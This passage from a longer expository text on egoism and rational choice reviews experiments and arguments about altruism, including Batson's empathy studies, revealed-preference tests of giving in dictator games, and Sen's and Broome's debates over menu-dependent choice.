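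The way our desires arise doesn't provide that evidence, though some people look for it there. Owen may have learned as a child to care about others because his parents rewarded him for it. But if he came to want other people's good for its own sake, egoism is false of him. The same is true of desires that evolved. We may want water only because thirst helped our ancestors to reproduce, but the desire is still for water.

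Sober and Wilson think evolution counts against egoism. A parent who only wants to avoid pain will look after a child if the child's distress hurts enough and helping seems the best way to stop the hurt. Either condition can fail, so a parent who also wants the child to do well for the child's own sake should be more reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a strong dislike of pain might produce more care than a weak direct concern. Stich, Doris and Roedder (2010), in *Altruism*, find neither side's evolutionary argument convincing and are more hopeful about social psychology.

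Hypothetical choices can show what an egoist ought to predict. Critics have put several to people who call themselves purely selfish. Would you die now to save the human race, or take one more comfortable year and then die with everybody else? Would you rather stub your toe or have a stranger suffer decades of torture? Would you steal a thousand dollars from a billionaire if nobody could discover it? A selfish person may answer that knowing about the torture would upset him, so critics add that he would never find out.

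A person who ultimately cares only about himself should take the extra year, spare his toe and keep the money, unless he gains something else by choosing otherwise. An egoist might reply that choosing the torture would feel horrible for a moment, and that this moment would be worse than a sore toe. The critic can test that claim by making the injury to the chooser slightly worse. The weakness of such questions is that people may not do what they say they would.

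### The Elaine experiment

We often work out what someone ultimately wants by watching what they do when circumstances change. Batson and Shaw imagine that Suzie is suddenly very attentive to Frank, who is rich. Frank wonders whether she likes him or wants him to take her to a concert. Then Suzie's father gives her two tickets. If she invites John instead of Frank, Frank can conclude that she was after the concert. Her earlier attentiveness was consistent with both aims, but once she had the tickets, only liking Frank would have given her a reason to invite him.

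In 1981 the psychologist C. Daniel Batson and four colleagues applied this reasoning to helping and asked whether people who feel empathy help in order to relieve their own distress. Batson and Shaw use "empathy" to mean feeling sympathetic, compassionate or tender towards a person in need, and distinguish it from personal distress, which means feeling anxious or upset oneself. In-Mind's *Altruism* classes Bernard Mandeville's older account of why we would save an innocent baby as a distress-relief explanation.

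The participants were 44 female psychology students. Each watched a recording of a young woman called Elaine, believing it was a live video link. Elaine was supposed to do up to ten rounds of a memory task while receiving electric shocks at random intervals. She clearly found the shocks very unpleasant. After the second round, she explained that a childhood accident with an electric fence had left her with a strong reaction to them. The experimenter's assistant then suggested that the observer might be willing to change places with Elaine.

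To produce high or low empathy, the researchers showed each participant a questionnaire that made Elaine's values and interests look either very similar to the participant's own or very different. Earlier work had found that people feel more empathy for those who seem similar to them. The researchers also told half the participants that they had to watch only the first two rounds, so they could leave without helping and see no more shocks. The other half expected to watch all ten.

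If people help only to relieve their own distress, they should help less when they can simply leave, and this should be as true of those who feel empathy as of those who don't. If empathy makes people want Elaine's suffering to end for her sake, leaving is no use to them, and they should help about as often whether escape is easy or difficult. The shares who offered to take the remaining shocks were:

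| | Low empathy | High empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy escape | 18% | 91% |
| Difficult escape | 64% | 82% |

Most participants with low empathy left when they could, as the distress-relief explanation predicts, but nearly all those with high empathy offered to help even though they were free to go. Each group had only eleven people, so the difference between 82 and 91 per cent is one person. The gap between 18 and 91 per cent, which matters most for the argument, is the difference between two people and ten.

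The result counts against the claim that empathic people help only to get away from an unpleasant sight. But a student who felt for Elaine might have expected to keep thinking about her after leaving, in which case leaving was not an easy escape from distress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that an experiment designed to answer this objection favoured Batson. The students might also have been trying to avoid something other than distress, such as guilt.

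### The search for a selfish motive

Over the next ten years psychologists tested one selfish explanation after another. Batson and Shaw count more than 20 experiments, each designed so that people with a particular selfish motive would behave differently from people concerned for the other person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the results for the main selfish explanations.

Batson found that participants who felt high empathy helped just as much when they believed that nobody would know what they had done. This is evidence against the idea that people who feel empathy help because they are especially afraid of what others will think if they don't.

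Perhaps they fear guilt, as Owen may have. If so, a good excuse should make them less willing to help. Batson gave participants an excuse by leading them to believe that few others had volunteered, which should make refusing feel more acceptable. The excuse did not reduce helping among those with high empathy.

A third possibility is that people help because they look forward to feeling good about themselves. Somebody who wants this reward has to do the helping personally, and should be disappointed to learn that the problem has gone away by itself. Batson found that the mood of participants with high empathy depended on whether the other person still needed help, not on whether the participants themselves had helped.

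In 1997, Robert Cialdini and colleagues suggested another explanation: when we feel close to someone, we partly merge that person with ourselves, so helping them is a way of helping ourselves. Soldiers who call one another brothers may seem to fit this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that nobody literally believes he lives in two bodies. If the boundary in our minds were merely blurred, our behaviour should be confused too. But Owen clearly distinguished his own body, which he put on the grenade, from the ones he was protecting.

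Determined egoists can still reply that people who feel empathy believe only helping will end their distress, or that different selfish motives were at work in different experiments. Researchers can test the first suggestion by asking people what they expect. The second is harder to test, but it gives up much of the simplicity that made egoism attractive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in an entry last revised in 2023, calls the experiments "very bad news" for egoism on the whole, while accepting that one can quibble with the details.

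The experiments suggest that the more careful egoists make predictions that can fail, because they say which benefit they have in mind. Feinberg's suspicion that egoists would let no conceivable behaviour count against them therefore seems unfair to this group. One fallback is what Gregory Kavka called predominant egoism, the view that people rarely act unselfishly, and do so mostly when the cost to them is small and the gain to others is large, or when family, friends or a favourite cause will benefit. This is plausible and allows for Owen as an exception, but it is not a law about all action, so nobody can use it to infer that Owen must have been selfish. The experiments don't show what Owen wanted either, because taking a few electric shocks is very different from dying.

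### Acting on somebody else's desire

Feinberg's reply to the ownership argument does not dispute its premise. Owen may have wanted only that his comrades live, but the desire was still his. The philosopher Martin Hollis used the name "philosophical egoism" for the view that people always act only on their own desires, however generous those desires are. In *Philosophical Egoism*, Schmid (2010) argues that even this view is false.

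Schmid's main example is a small favour. In 2007 the economist Herbert Gintis was outside a conference building in Chicago and couldn't find the button that opened the doors. A passer-by pressed it for him and left without waiting for thanks. Schmid thinks that if someone had asked her why, she would probably have said "because he couldn't find it". Citing her own desire to be helpful would be slightly artificial. Taken at face value, her explanation refers to what Gintis was trying to do, not to anything she wanted.

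A critic may say that the helper has given a justification and left out her motive because it is obvious. To meet this objection, Schmid adds a colleague who stands nearer to the button, sees the problem and does nothing. Both have the same justification for helping, so it can't explain why only one helped. Yet it would still be natural for the helper to say that Gintis wanted to get in and her colleague didn't bother.

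A deeper objection draws on the common view among philosophers that a movement is someone's action because it comes from that person's own desires and beliefs. If Gintis's desire moved the woman's finger, then pressing the button would seem to be his action, and she would be something like his puppet. Schmid answers by separating intentions from the desires that motivate them. The woman intended to press the button, so the action was hers, but the desire that gave her a reason to form this intention was Gintis's. She became aware of his desire through empathy, much as she might notice her own thirst and form the intention to drink.

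He also denies that she was just following the rules of politeness. When someone with a stutter is stuck on a word, many people feel an impulse to finish the sentence, but politeness requires them to suppress it. So people can feel an impulse to help others do what they are trying to do even when no social rule favours it. He thinks that acting only on desires we have made our own is a cultural ideal of maturity, which people often fail to live up to. Amartya Sen makes a related claim about acting on other people's goals.

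Whether Schmid is right depends largely on what a desire is. On a common theory, to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about, so the woman's readiness to press the button is already a desire that Gintis get in. Philosophical egoism is then true of her, but we learn very little from it. Schmid finds this theory unsatisfactory because people sometimes fail to act on what they take to be their strongest desire. If a desire is instead something the agent can feel as a pull, the woman may have felt no such pull of her own and still pressed the button on purpose. The strongest-desire thesis would then be false of her. An observer could still rank "Gintis gets in" above "Gintis stays outside" and find that all her choices that morning fit that ranking.

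## Students dividing money with a stranger: do generous choices fit one ordering?

Nina is sitting in a classroom with about 35 other students. She has 60 tokens to divide between herself and one of them, and neither will learn who the other is. Each token she keeps earns her one point, and each token she passes earns the stranger two. Each point is worth ten cents. If she keeps 40 tokens and passes 20, they will get $4 each.

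Many people in Nina's position give something away, so they are not simply maximising their own income. Their choices may still fit one ordering, as long as it ranks splits of the money by what both people get. But there may also be no ordering that fits. Nina might give on a whim, or have one idea of fairness when giving costs her little and another when it costs her a lot.

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, tested these possibilities on 176 students from economics courses. Each student made eight decisions like Nina's, and one group of 34 made three more. The experimenters then picked a decision at random and paid out real money according to it, so students had a reason to take all of them seriously. These are the eight decisions that everyone made:

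| Tokens | Points per token kept | Points per token passed | Average number passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | 1 | 8.0 |
| 40 | 1 | 3 | 12.8 |
| 60 | 2 | 1 | 12.7 |
| 60 | 1 | 2 | 19.4 |
| 75 | 2 | 1 | 15.5 |
| 75 | 1 | 2 | 22.7 |
| 60 | 1 | 1 | 14.6 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 23.0 |

On average, students passed about a fifth of their tokens when giving was expensive and just under a third when it was cheap. Andreoni and Miller also checked each student's choices separately, because an average can look sensible even when individuals are inconsistent.

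### Looking for contradictions

Samuelson's weak axiom compares choices two at a time. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, also covers chains of choices. If Nina picks split A when she could have afforded split B, economists infer that A is at least as good to her as B. If B would have left her with tokens to spare, they infer that A is strictly better, because she could have had B plus more money for both people. If she picks A over B, B over C and C over D, they infer that A is at least as good as D. Her choices satisfy GARP if, whenever such a chain leads from A to D, she never picks D when A would have left her with tokens to spare.

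In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that the generalised axiom is the only condition that needs checking. As *Individual Preferences for Giving* (Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, 2005) states his theorem, a finite set of choices from budgets like these satisfies the axiom if and only if some non-satiated utility function rationalises it. "Non-satiated" means roughly that a slightly better split always exists. This condition is needed because a function that gives every split the same number would rationalise any choices. Afriat also showed that if a non-satiated function rationalises the choices, so does one that is continuous and increases with the payoffs.

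One short half of the proof is by contradiction. If a utility function fits the choices, its values can never rise along a chain from A to D. But picking D when A would have left tokens to spare would mean that D has a higher value than A. The other half constructs a utility function from the choices. It finds a utility for each chosen split and a value for an extra token at that point. Together these give a straight-line estimate of how good any other split is, and the function takes the lowest of these estimates.

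Suppose Nina breaks the axiom by giving the stranger more when each token she passes loses her more points. She has 75 tokens to divide. When each token is worth two points if she keeps it and one if she passes it, she keeps 10 and passes 65, so she gets 20 points and the stranger gets 65. When each token is worth one point if she keeps it and two if she passes it, she keeps 65 and passes 10, so she gets 65 points and the stranger gets 20.

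On the first of these budgets, 65 points for herself and 20 for the stranger would have cost 32.5 + 20 = 52.5 tokens, leaving 22.5 unspent. She could have given both people more than that by, for example, keeping 43 tokens and passing 32. She chose 20 points for herself and 65 for the stranger, so she must rank that split above 65 and 20. On the other budget, she could have kept 32 tokens and passed 43, giving herself 32 points and the stranger 86, which is better for both than 20 and 65. She chose 65 and 20, so she must rank that split above 20 and 65. No utility function that increases with both payoffs can rank each of these splits above the other.

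People can also break the axiom by misplacing a token or two, so economists measure how serious a contradiction is. To calculate Afriat's critical cost efficiency index, we count a split as one Nina turned down only if it would have cost no more than a certain fraction of her budget. The index is the largest fraction at which the contradictions disappear. Each split she turned down would have cost 52.5 of her 75 tokens, so her index is 52.5/75 = 0.70. Someone whose choices never conflict scores 1. Andreoni and Miller treated scores below 0.95 as serious violations, a threshold suggested by the economist Hal Varian.

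### How consistent the students were

Of the 176 students, 18 broke at least one of the axioms that Andreoni and Miller checked. Fourteen of these still scored 1 on the index, because a tiny change in their choices would have removed the conflict. Only three students scored below 0.95, and the lowest score was 0.83. The other 173, or 98 per cent, chose almost exactly as if they were maximising a utility function.

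To check whether the test was too easy to pass, Andreoni and Miller simulated 50,000 people who chose at random. On the eight budgets, 78.1 per cent broke the axioms, and on the eleven, 94.7 per cent did. When they instead drew each simulated choice from those real students had made on the same budget, the failure rates were 76.4 and 85.7 per cent. Only about one real student in ten broke any axiom, so luck can't explain the result. The 0.95 threshold is less impressive, because Fisman and colleagues found that random choices from eight budgets produced an average index of 0.91.

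Many students followed a simple rule exactly. Forty of them (22.7 per cent) kept everything every time, which maximises s, the number of points for oneself. Another 25 (14.2 per cent) always gave both people the same number of points, which maximises min(s, o), where o is the number of points for the other person. Another 11 (6.2 per cent) gave the tokens to whichever person would get more points from them, which maximises s + o. With Nina's 60 tokens, a student who equalises points passes 20, so both people get 40 points. A student who maximises the total passes all 60, so the stranger gets 120. If the values of kept and passed tokens are reversed, the first student passes 40 tokens and the second passes none.

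Andreoni and Miller sorted the remaining 57 per cent by which rule their choices came closest to, and fitted this function to each group:

U = (a·s^ρ + (1 − a)·o^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number a is the weight on the student's own payoff, and ρ describes how readily the student trades one person's points for the other's. When ρ is 1, only the weighted total matters, and when it is very negative, the smaller payoff matters most. The estimate of a was 0.76 for the group closest to selfishness, 0.65 for the group closest to equalising and 0.58 for the group closest to maximising the total. The researchers then used their results to predict that between 6 and 22 per cent of choices in the prisoner's dilemma would be cooperative. In this game, each of two players earns more by not cooperating, whatever the other does. In an earlier experiment of theirs, about 20 per cent of choices were cooperative.

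The analysis so far assumes that people prefer more money for themselves, but some might give up money to keep others from getting ahead. The group of 34 therefore made five more decisions, in which each person's number of tokens was fixed and the student chose what a token was worth, from nothing to ten cents. In one, the student had 10 tokens and the stranger had 130. At ten cents a token, the student would get $1 and the stranger $13; at six cents, the student would get 60 cents and the stranger $7.80.

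Students chose the full ten cents in 88 per cent of these decisions. Eight of the 34 sometimes chose less, mostly when the stranger would have got far more than they did, but only one ever reduced the value to zero. An ordering of the standard curved shape still fits all the choices of four of these eight, provided it sometimes ranks less money for both people above more. No such ordering fits the choices of the other four. A person can therefore be spiteful and still choose consistently.

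Fisman and colleagues ran a much harder test, in which 76 Berkeley undergraduates each made 50 decisions by clicking on a graph of the possible splits. Each decision used a new, randomly drawn budget. Every student who gave any money away broke the generalised axiom at least once, even though the researchers ignored differences of up to one token. The only eight students who never broke it had kept everything every time.

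Most of the violations were small. The efficiency index was above 0.90 for 54 of the 76 students and above 0.95 for 41. The researchers also simulated 25,000 random choosers, all of whom broke the axiom. Their average index was 0.60, and only 12 scored above 0.90. So a single ordering of payoffs is a good approximation for most of these students, but not all, and it is hardly ever exact for those who give.

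Each student made 50 choices, which also let the researchers estimate a separate utility function for each of the 45 who were reasonably consistent and not entirely selfish. When giving became more expensive, 22 of them kept a larger share of their budget, which suggests they cared about the total the two people received. Another 14 kept a smaller share, which suggests they cared more about equality.

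### Paying to leave the game

Economists have proposed many other utility functions for people who care about what others get. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, review the main ones. The best known is Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's, which subtracts a penalty for inequality from one's own payoff. For two people it is:

U = s − α·max(o − s, 0) − β·max(s − o, 0)

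Here α measures how much a person dislikes being behind and β how much they dislike being ahead. Suppose Nina has $10 to divide with someone who has nothing. Giving away a dollar costs her $1 and narrows the gap by $2, so she gains 2β − 1. She gives away half if β is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below. The function doesn't fit a student who passes all 60 tokens so that the stranger gets 120 points, because that student has chosen to be far behind.

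Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin proposed a more flexible function, whose weights on the two payoffs depend on who is ahead. In their experiments, a version with positive weights on both payoffs was consistent with 97 per cent of the data, compared with 75 per cent for dislike of inequality and 68 per cent for self-interest.

These functions all depend only on how much money each person gets. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) tested this assumption in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, using the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money and the other has no say. Forty students decided how to divide $10 with somebody in the same room who didn't yet know about the game. Before telling the receivers anything, the experimenters offered each of the forty $9 to leave. A receiver whose partner left would get nothing and would never learn there had been money to share.

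Eleven of the 40 students left with the $9. When the researchers repeated the experiment, 9 of 21 did. Across both groups, 17 of the 43 students who had decided to give something away took the $9 instead, as did 3 of the 18 who had decided to keep all $10.

A student who first chose to keep $7 and give $3 could have kept all $10, so she found that split at least as good as keeping $10 and giving nothing. When she then left with $9, she preferred $9 for herself and nothing for the other person to the $7 and $3 split. If a single ordering of payoffs explains both choices, she must prefer $9 to $10 when the other person gets nothing either way. The three students who swapped $10 for $9 showed this preference directly. An ordering can include this preference, but not if it ranks more money for oneself as better.

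The researchers suspected that these students cared about what the receiver would think of them. They ran a private version of the game in which the receiver would get any gift as an unexplained extra payment, with a note of thanks for taking part. Only 1 of 24 students paid to leave this version, compared with 9 of 21 in the version that wasn't private. The groups were small, but the gap is large. If students had left the non-private version to escape responsibility for the decision, or because they thought the experimenters wanted them to, privacy should have made no difference.

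Dana and colleagues compare this behaviour to crossing the street to avoid a beggar. They also describe a 1973 experiment in which a man who sounded African American telephoned white liberals and conservatives. He said he had used his last dime on a wrong number and asked them to call a tow truck. The liberals were more likely than the conservatives to help if they heard his request, but also more likely to hang up before he could make it.

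The problem can arise even when leaving costs nothing. Capraro and colleagues report that Edward Lazear, Ulrike Malmendier and Roberto Weber offered people the full sum for not playing. Some people who would share the money in the game preferred to opt out and keep it all. But they could have kept it all in the game too, so they chose a payoff in one setting that they would reject in the other.

### Adding an option to take

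List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, changed the game differently. In his basic version, the dictator started with $10 and the other student with $5, and the dictator could give away up to $5. In other groups, the dictator could also take some of the other student's money. In the last group, both students had first earned their money by sorting mail for a charity for half an hour.

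| What the dictator could do | Number of dictators | Share who gave | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5 of earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

A fall in giving doesn't by itself refute an ordering of payoffs, because some people might rank taking a dollar above giving and giving above doing nothing. But Capraro and colleagues report that only about 20 per cent took the dollar when that was the most they could take. About 45 per cent therefore neither gave nor took, compared with 29 per cent in the basic version. If each person followed a fixed ranking of payoffs, adding an option could not lead more people to do nothing. In groups this small, chance could explain part of the rise, though Nicholas Bardsley had already found that people became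 less willing to give when they could also take.

The two groups that could take up to $5 faced the same possible payoffs. The median dictator took $4.50 when the money was a windfall, but two-thirds neither gave nor took when the students had earned it. A ranking of payoffs alone can't explain the difference, because it doesn't include where the money came from.

List suggests that the options affect which social norm people apply. Doing nothing is the most selfish choice when a dictator can only give, but it can seem fairly decent when the dictator could also take money.

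### Adding image, norms and wording

A natural response to these experiments is to include more in the utility function than money. Dana and colleagues adapt a formula that Pierpaolo Battigalli and Martin Dufwenberg devised for people who tip what they think a taxi driver expects:

U = X − m − a·|μ − m|

X is the sum the dictator has to divide, m is her gift, and μ is how much she thinks the receiver expects. The number a measures how much she minds departing from that expectation. Suppose X is $10 and μ is $5. If a is 2, giving $5 has a utility of 5 and giving nothing has a utility of 10 − 2 × 5 = 0, so she gives $5 if she stays. But she would rather leave, because the receiver then expects nothing and her utility is 9. If a is 0.5, she would keep everything if she stayed, for a utility of 7.5, so she would still rather leave. If a is below 0.2, she stays and keeps the $10. In the private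 game μ is zero, so she has no reason to pay to leave.

This ordering accounts for choices that seemed contradictory, but it doesn't explain all the giving. Under the formula, anyone who would give $5 because they think the receiver expects it should leave when offered $9. Yet 26 of the 61 students stayed and gave. In the private game, 13 of 24 gave although nobody expected a gift. Dana and colleagues accept that some people genuinely care about others, so a better formula would need a term for that too.

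If we kept adding terms to the formula until it fitted everybody, it would be useless as a test. Deb, Gazzale and Kotchen (2012) point out in *Testing Motives for Charitable Giving* that if a person's utility can depend in any way on what everybody keeps and gives, the theory rules out almost no choices. When other people's behaviour changes, the theorist can say that the person's ranking changed too. The researchers therefore allowed only a few specified terms. They told students what earlier participants had done with the same budgets, then asked them to divide tokens between themselves and a local charity.

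A model in which people care about their own money and the size of their own gift fitted 50 per cent of the students. Replacing the size of the gift with the total the charity received raised this to 58 per cent, and including both raised it to 72 per cent. Models in which people also compare themselves with others fitted 80 or 81 per cent, depending on whether they compare what they give or what they keep. A model with more terms tends to fit more people because it rules out less, so the researchers adjusted these figures for how easily random choices would have passed each test.

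Another safeguard is to measure the added term separately from the choices it is meant to explain. *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (Capraro and Perc, 2021) describes how Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber did this for social norms. They asked people to rate possible actions from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate", and paid them for giving the most common answer, so that they had a reason to report what they thought others approved of rather than their own opinion. People rated avoiding a dictator game as much less inappropriate than keeping all the money in one. They also rated keeping everything as less inappropriate when the player could have taken money from the other person. If people care about both money and appropriateness, these ratings explain why some of them leave the game and why fewer give when they could also take.

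Capraro and Perc think people's own ideas of right and wrong matter more in anonymous games than what they think others approve of. In one experiment they cite, advice about what others considered appropriate made dictators more generous only when their choices were public. In another, people gave more after stating what they personally thought was right.

Even the words that describe an option can change what people choose. In their review, Capraro and colleagues discuss a game in which a person picks between an equal division among three people and an unequal one with a larger total. More people chose the unequal division when the experimenters labelled it "more generous", and more chose the equal division when they labelled it "more fair", although the money was the same in both cases. Capraro and colleagues conclude that economists should study language-based preferences, which depend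 partly on how the options are described.

If an ordering ranks descriptions, it can rank "the generous division" and "the unfair division" differently even if they lead to the same payoffs. This explains the effect of the labels, but it brings back Border's problem of what counts as the same option, since a theorist could treat any change of wording as a new option. To keep the theory testable, economists need to predict which words matter, for example from independent ratings of how moral each label sounds, and then check whether choices change as predicted.

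### One ordering, several motives

Andreoni and Miller conclude that "altruism is rational", by which they mean that generous choices can fit a well-behaved ordering. This doesn't show that the students cared about the strangers, because people can choose the same division out of generosity, guilt, a wish to come out ahead or indifference, as Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) note in *Inferring Hidden Motives*. When the sum is fixed and the dictator starts with all of it, each dollar given away both helps the other person and reduces inequality, until they have equal amounts. Varying the value of the tokens separates these two aims, because someone who wants equal amounts then chooses differently from someone who wants the largest total.

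In their own experiment, Stanley and colleagues asked people to choose between pairs of divisions with many combinations of payoffs, and compared 526 possible utility functions. Most people put some positive weight on a stranger's payoff, but about nine times as much on their own. They minded being ahead more than being behind, the opposite of what Fehr and Schmidt assumed. The researchers call this dislike of being ahead "guilt", but they estimate only how much being ahead affects a person's choices. A person might avoid being ahead out of principle or habit without feeling guilty.

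Apparently selfish choices are just as hard to interpret. When Dana and colleagues interviewed participants after their experiments, some said that they ought to keep all $10 and that other people expected them to. The researchers suggest that such people might prefer to share but keep the money because they think they are supposed to. Someone who never gives anything away may therefore be following a norm, even though U = s fits all their choices.

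To tell two motives apart, researchers have to change something that matters to people with only one of them, as Batson did when he let students stop watching Elaine's shocks. Suppose that Nina always splits money equally with the stranger because she wants the stranger to do as well as she does. Tom does the same because he can't bear the stranger thinking he is mean. The function min(s, o) fits both people's choices equally well on all eleven budgets, and each would give away $5 of their $10 in a dictator game. If an experimenter then offered each $9 to leave without the stranger ever knowing, Tom would accept, but Nina would stay.

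## A guest who leaves the last apple: when the ranking changes with the menu

Clara is at dinner with people she hardly knows. When the fruit basket reaches her, it holds one green apple. She would enjoy it, but somebody else might want it, so she takes nothing. At a second dinner, the basket holds a green apple and a red one, and she takes the green one. Her choice changes because of an option she doesn't use, just as some of List's students stopped giving money away once they could also take it.

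In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1993) used a case like this against contraction consistency, a condition that economists often treat as part of rationality. It requires an agent who picks an option from a menu to pick it also from any smaller menu that still contains it. At the second dinner Clara can have nothing, the green apple or the red apple, and she picks the green one. If we remove the red apple, the condition requires her to pick the green one again. But at the first dinner, where she can have only the green apple or nothing, she takes nothing. She also breaks Samuelson's weak axiom, which rules out choosing the green apple over nothing at one dinner and doing the reverse at another.

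No single ordering of these options explains both choices. It would have to rank taking nothing above the green apple to explain the first dinner, and the green apple at least as high as taking nothing to explain the second. A tie would allow both choices, but it would also allow her to take the last apple, which she never does. Ignoring the difference between the apples doesn't help, because both menus are then "an apple or nothing" and she has chosen differently from the same menu.

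Politeness is only one source of menu dependence, Sen's term for the way choices vary with what else is available. A reader may buy the government's newspaper when several are on sale, but boycott it when the government has banned the others. A man may accept an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance, but stay at home if the host also offers cocaine.

A fixed ordering can explain the tea case because the man learns something about his host from the larger menu, whereas Clara learns nothing comparable from the red apple. Suppose tea in a house without drugs is worth 10 to him, staying at home 6, and tea in a house with drugs 0. If he thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the house is free of drugs, tea has an expected utility of 9, so he goes. Once the host offers cocaine, that chance falls to zero, so he stays at home. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura,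 2008) explains that he chooses between items on a menu but ranks their consequences, and that this ranking can stay the same when the menu changes.

### Inconsistent with what?

Sen concluded that internal consistency, meaning consistency judged from choices alone, is an "essentially confused" idea. Two statements can contradict each other because of their content, but acts such as taking an apple and leaving one conflict only in relation to something the agent wants or values. If Clara's only aim is to get fruit, she failed at the first dinner. If she wants fruit but doesn't want to deprive anyone else, she did well at both. An observer with only a list of what she took can't tell which aim she had.

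An agent can also pass the test while failing by its own standards. Suppose Clara's brother Felix is just as anxious not to be greedy, but he is absent-minded and always takes an apple, even the last one. An ordering that ranks taking an apple above taking nothing fits all his choices, though he repeatedly defeats his own aim. Osmani, in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, describes internal consistency as neither necessary nor sufficient for maximising an objective.

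In a passage that Osmani quotes, Sen writes that someone like Clara has a clear ordering for each menu, though the ordering varies with the menu. He did not infer that she maximises nothing. The claim that she has an ordering for each menu is very weak by itself, because whatever a person takes from a single menu, some ordering puts it first.

Sen later argued, in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), that preferences may depend on how a choice is made, including who makes it. If the host put the last apple on Clara's plate, she might eat it happily. Osmani explains that Sen distinguishes a "culmination outcome", such as having an apple, from a "comprehensive outcome", which also includes how that outcome came about. Clara may have a stable ranking of comprehensive outcomes even if she has no stable ranking of culmination outcomes.

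These arguments make it hard to call someone irrational just for breaking an axiom. They matter less to an economist who uses the axiom only as a hypothesis about behaviour. For that economist, Clara's choices refute the claim that she has a single ranking of taking an apple and taking nothing, but they don't show whether she is rational.

### Calling it the last apple

The usual reply to Sen is that he has described the options badly. At the first dinner, Clara is choosing between the last apple and nothing, rather than between any apple and nothing. If "an apple when others remain" has a utility of 3, "nothing" has 2 and "the last apple" has 1, she maximises utility at both dinners. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, take the same view of a guest choosing a slice of cake. If we know he cares about seeming greedy, they think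 we should include greediness in the description of what he chooses.

The philosopher John Broome asked where such redescription would end. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) sets out Broome's argument. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. He explains that he would look like a coward if he stayed at home when he could have gone mountaineering. We can therefore split staying at home into two outcomes, so that his preferences no longer form a circle. Maurice ranks staying at home instead of visiting Rome first, then Rome, then mountaineering, and staying at home instead of mountaineering last.

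This method works for any choices. If we label every option with its menu and the time of the choice, no labelled option appears twice, so no two choices can conflict. We can then assign a utility of 1 to every labelled option the agent took and 0 to every one it left, and the agent has maximised utility each time. Even the stamp collector who pays thirty cents to end up with the stamp she started with satisfies the axioms. Transitivity then rules out no choices, which Broome considered unacceptable. A theorist can assign utilities to whole histories of behaviour in the same way.

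Broome proposed treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Taking the last apple may deprive somebody else, which is a good reason to prefer taking nothing, so Clara's redescription is legitimate. The day of the week is usually not a good reason to prefer one fruit to another, so a person whose choice depends on it would still be inconsistent.

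He also suggested a variant that allows any distinction between outcomes but requires people to be indifferent when the difference gives no good reason for a preference. If Maurice's fear of looking like a coward is not a good reason, he must be indifferent between the two ways of staying at home, so he can't rank one of them above Rome and mountaineering and the other below both.

The main objection to both versions is that they bring judgements of value into a theory that was supposed to leave values to the agent. David Hume thought it was not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. Moderate Humeans hold that any preferences are rational as long as they are consistent with one another. But on Broome's proposal, we have to decide which differences justify a preference before we can check for consistency. In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, Broome (1993)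 accepts this, but he argues that without such judgements moderate Humeans must allow any pattern of preferences.

Broome's rule is also awkward for anyone who wants to predict behaviour. Suppose another guest, Ines, thinks odd numbers are unlucky. She takes an apple from a basket of two but nothing from a basket of one or three. Unless this superstition gives her a good reason, Broome's rule treats an apple from two and an apple from three as the same outcome, so her choices are inconsistent. A psychologist trying to predict her choices needs to treat them as different outcomes.

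James Dreier offered a test that depends on the agent's own concerns. We ask Maurice to imagine a choice he could never face, between mountaineering and "staying at home instead of visiting Rome". If he would prefer to stay at home, he cares about what he is turning down, and the redescription is legitimate. If he hadn't noticed that his preferences were circular, he is irrational.

Mamou objects that this test can fail people who have equally good explanations for their preferences. Mauricette has the same circular preferences as Maurice, but her reason is that Rome makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed at home. She loves skiing and would choose the mountains over home in the imaginary case too, so she fails Dreier's test. Mamou argues that standard decision theory assumes a description of the options that already includes everything relevant to the agent. Decision theory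 has no method for deciding whether a description is complete in this way, and Mamou thinks we need a separate theory for this.

The host could get some of the missing evidence about Clara by mentioning that there is a full crate of apples in the kitchen. If Clara then takes the last apple from the basket, she was probably leaving it for others. If she still refuses, she may just dislike emptying the basket.

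### Choosing the best of what a norm permits

Bossert and Suzumura treat the last apple as an ordinary apple and represent Clara's manners separately. In their model, a norm is a list of menus, each paired with an option the agent may not choose from that menu. For these two dinners, Clara's norm has one entry, which forbids her to take the green apple when the only alternative is taking nothing. She chooses the best permitted option according to a fixed ordering that puts apples above nothing. At the first dinner, the only permitted option is to take nothing. At the second, she may take either apple, so she takes one.

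The two accounts differ on what Clara prefers when one apple is left. If we treat "the last apple" as a separate option, she leaves it because she prefers taking nothing. On Bossert and Suzumura's account, she still ranks the apple higher but follows a rule against taking it. Both accounts fit her two choices. Bossert and Suzumura's account leaves room for what Sen calls commitment, acting on a principle or for others in a way that one's own expected welfare does not explain.

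The model still rules out some choices. Suppose a basket holds two apples and two bananas, and Clara will take only an apple. Then someone adds two pears, and she will take only a banana. Her rule against taking the last fruit of a kind applies to neither basket. The first choice shows that she ranks apples above bananas, and the second shows the reverse, so no ordering fits both.

Bossert and Suzumura prove that choices fit an ordering under a given norm if and only if they meet one condition. An agent who chooses an option when another is also permitted reveals that the first is at least as good as the second. The condition is that if chains of these comparisons lead from one permitted option to every permitted option on a menu, that option must be among those the agent would choose from the menu.

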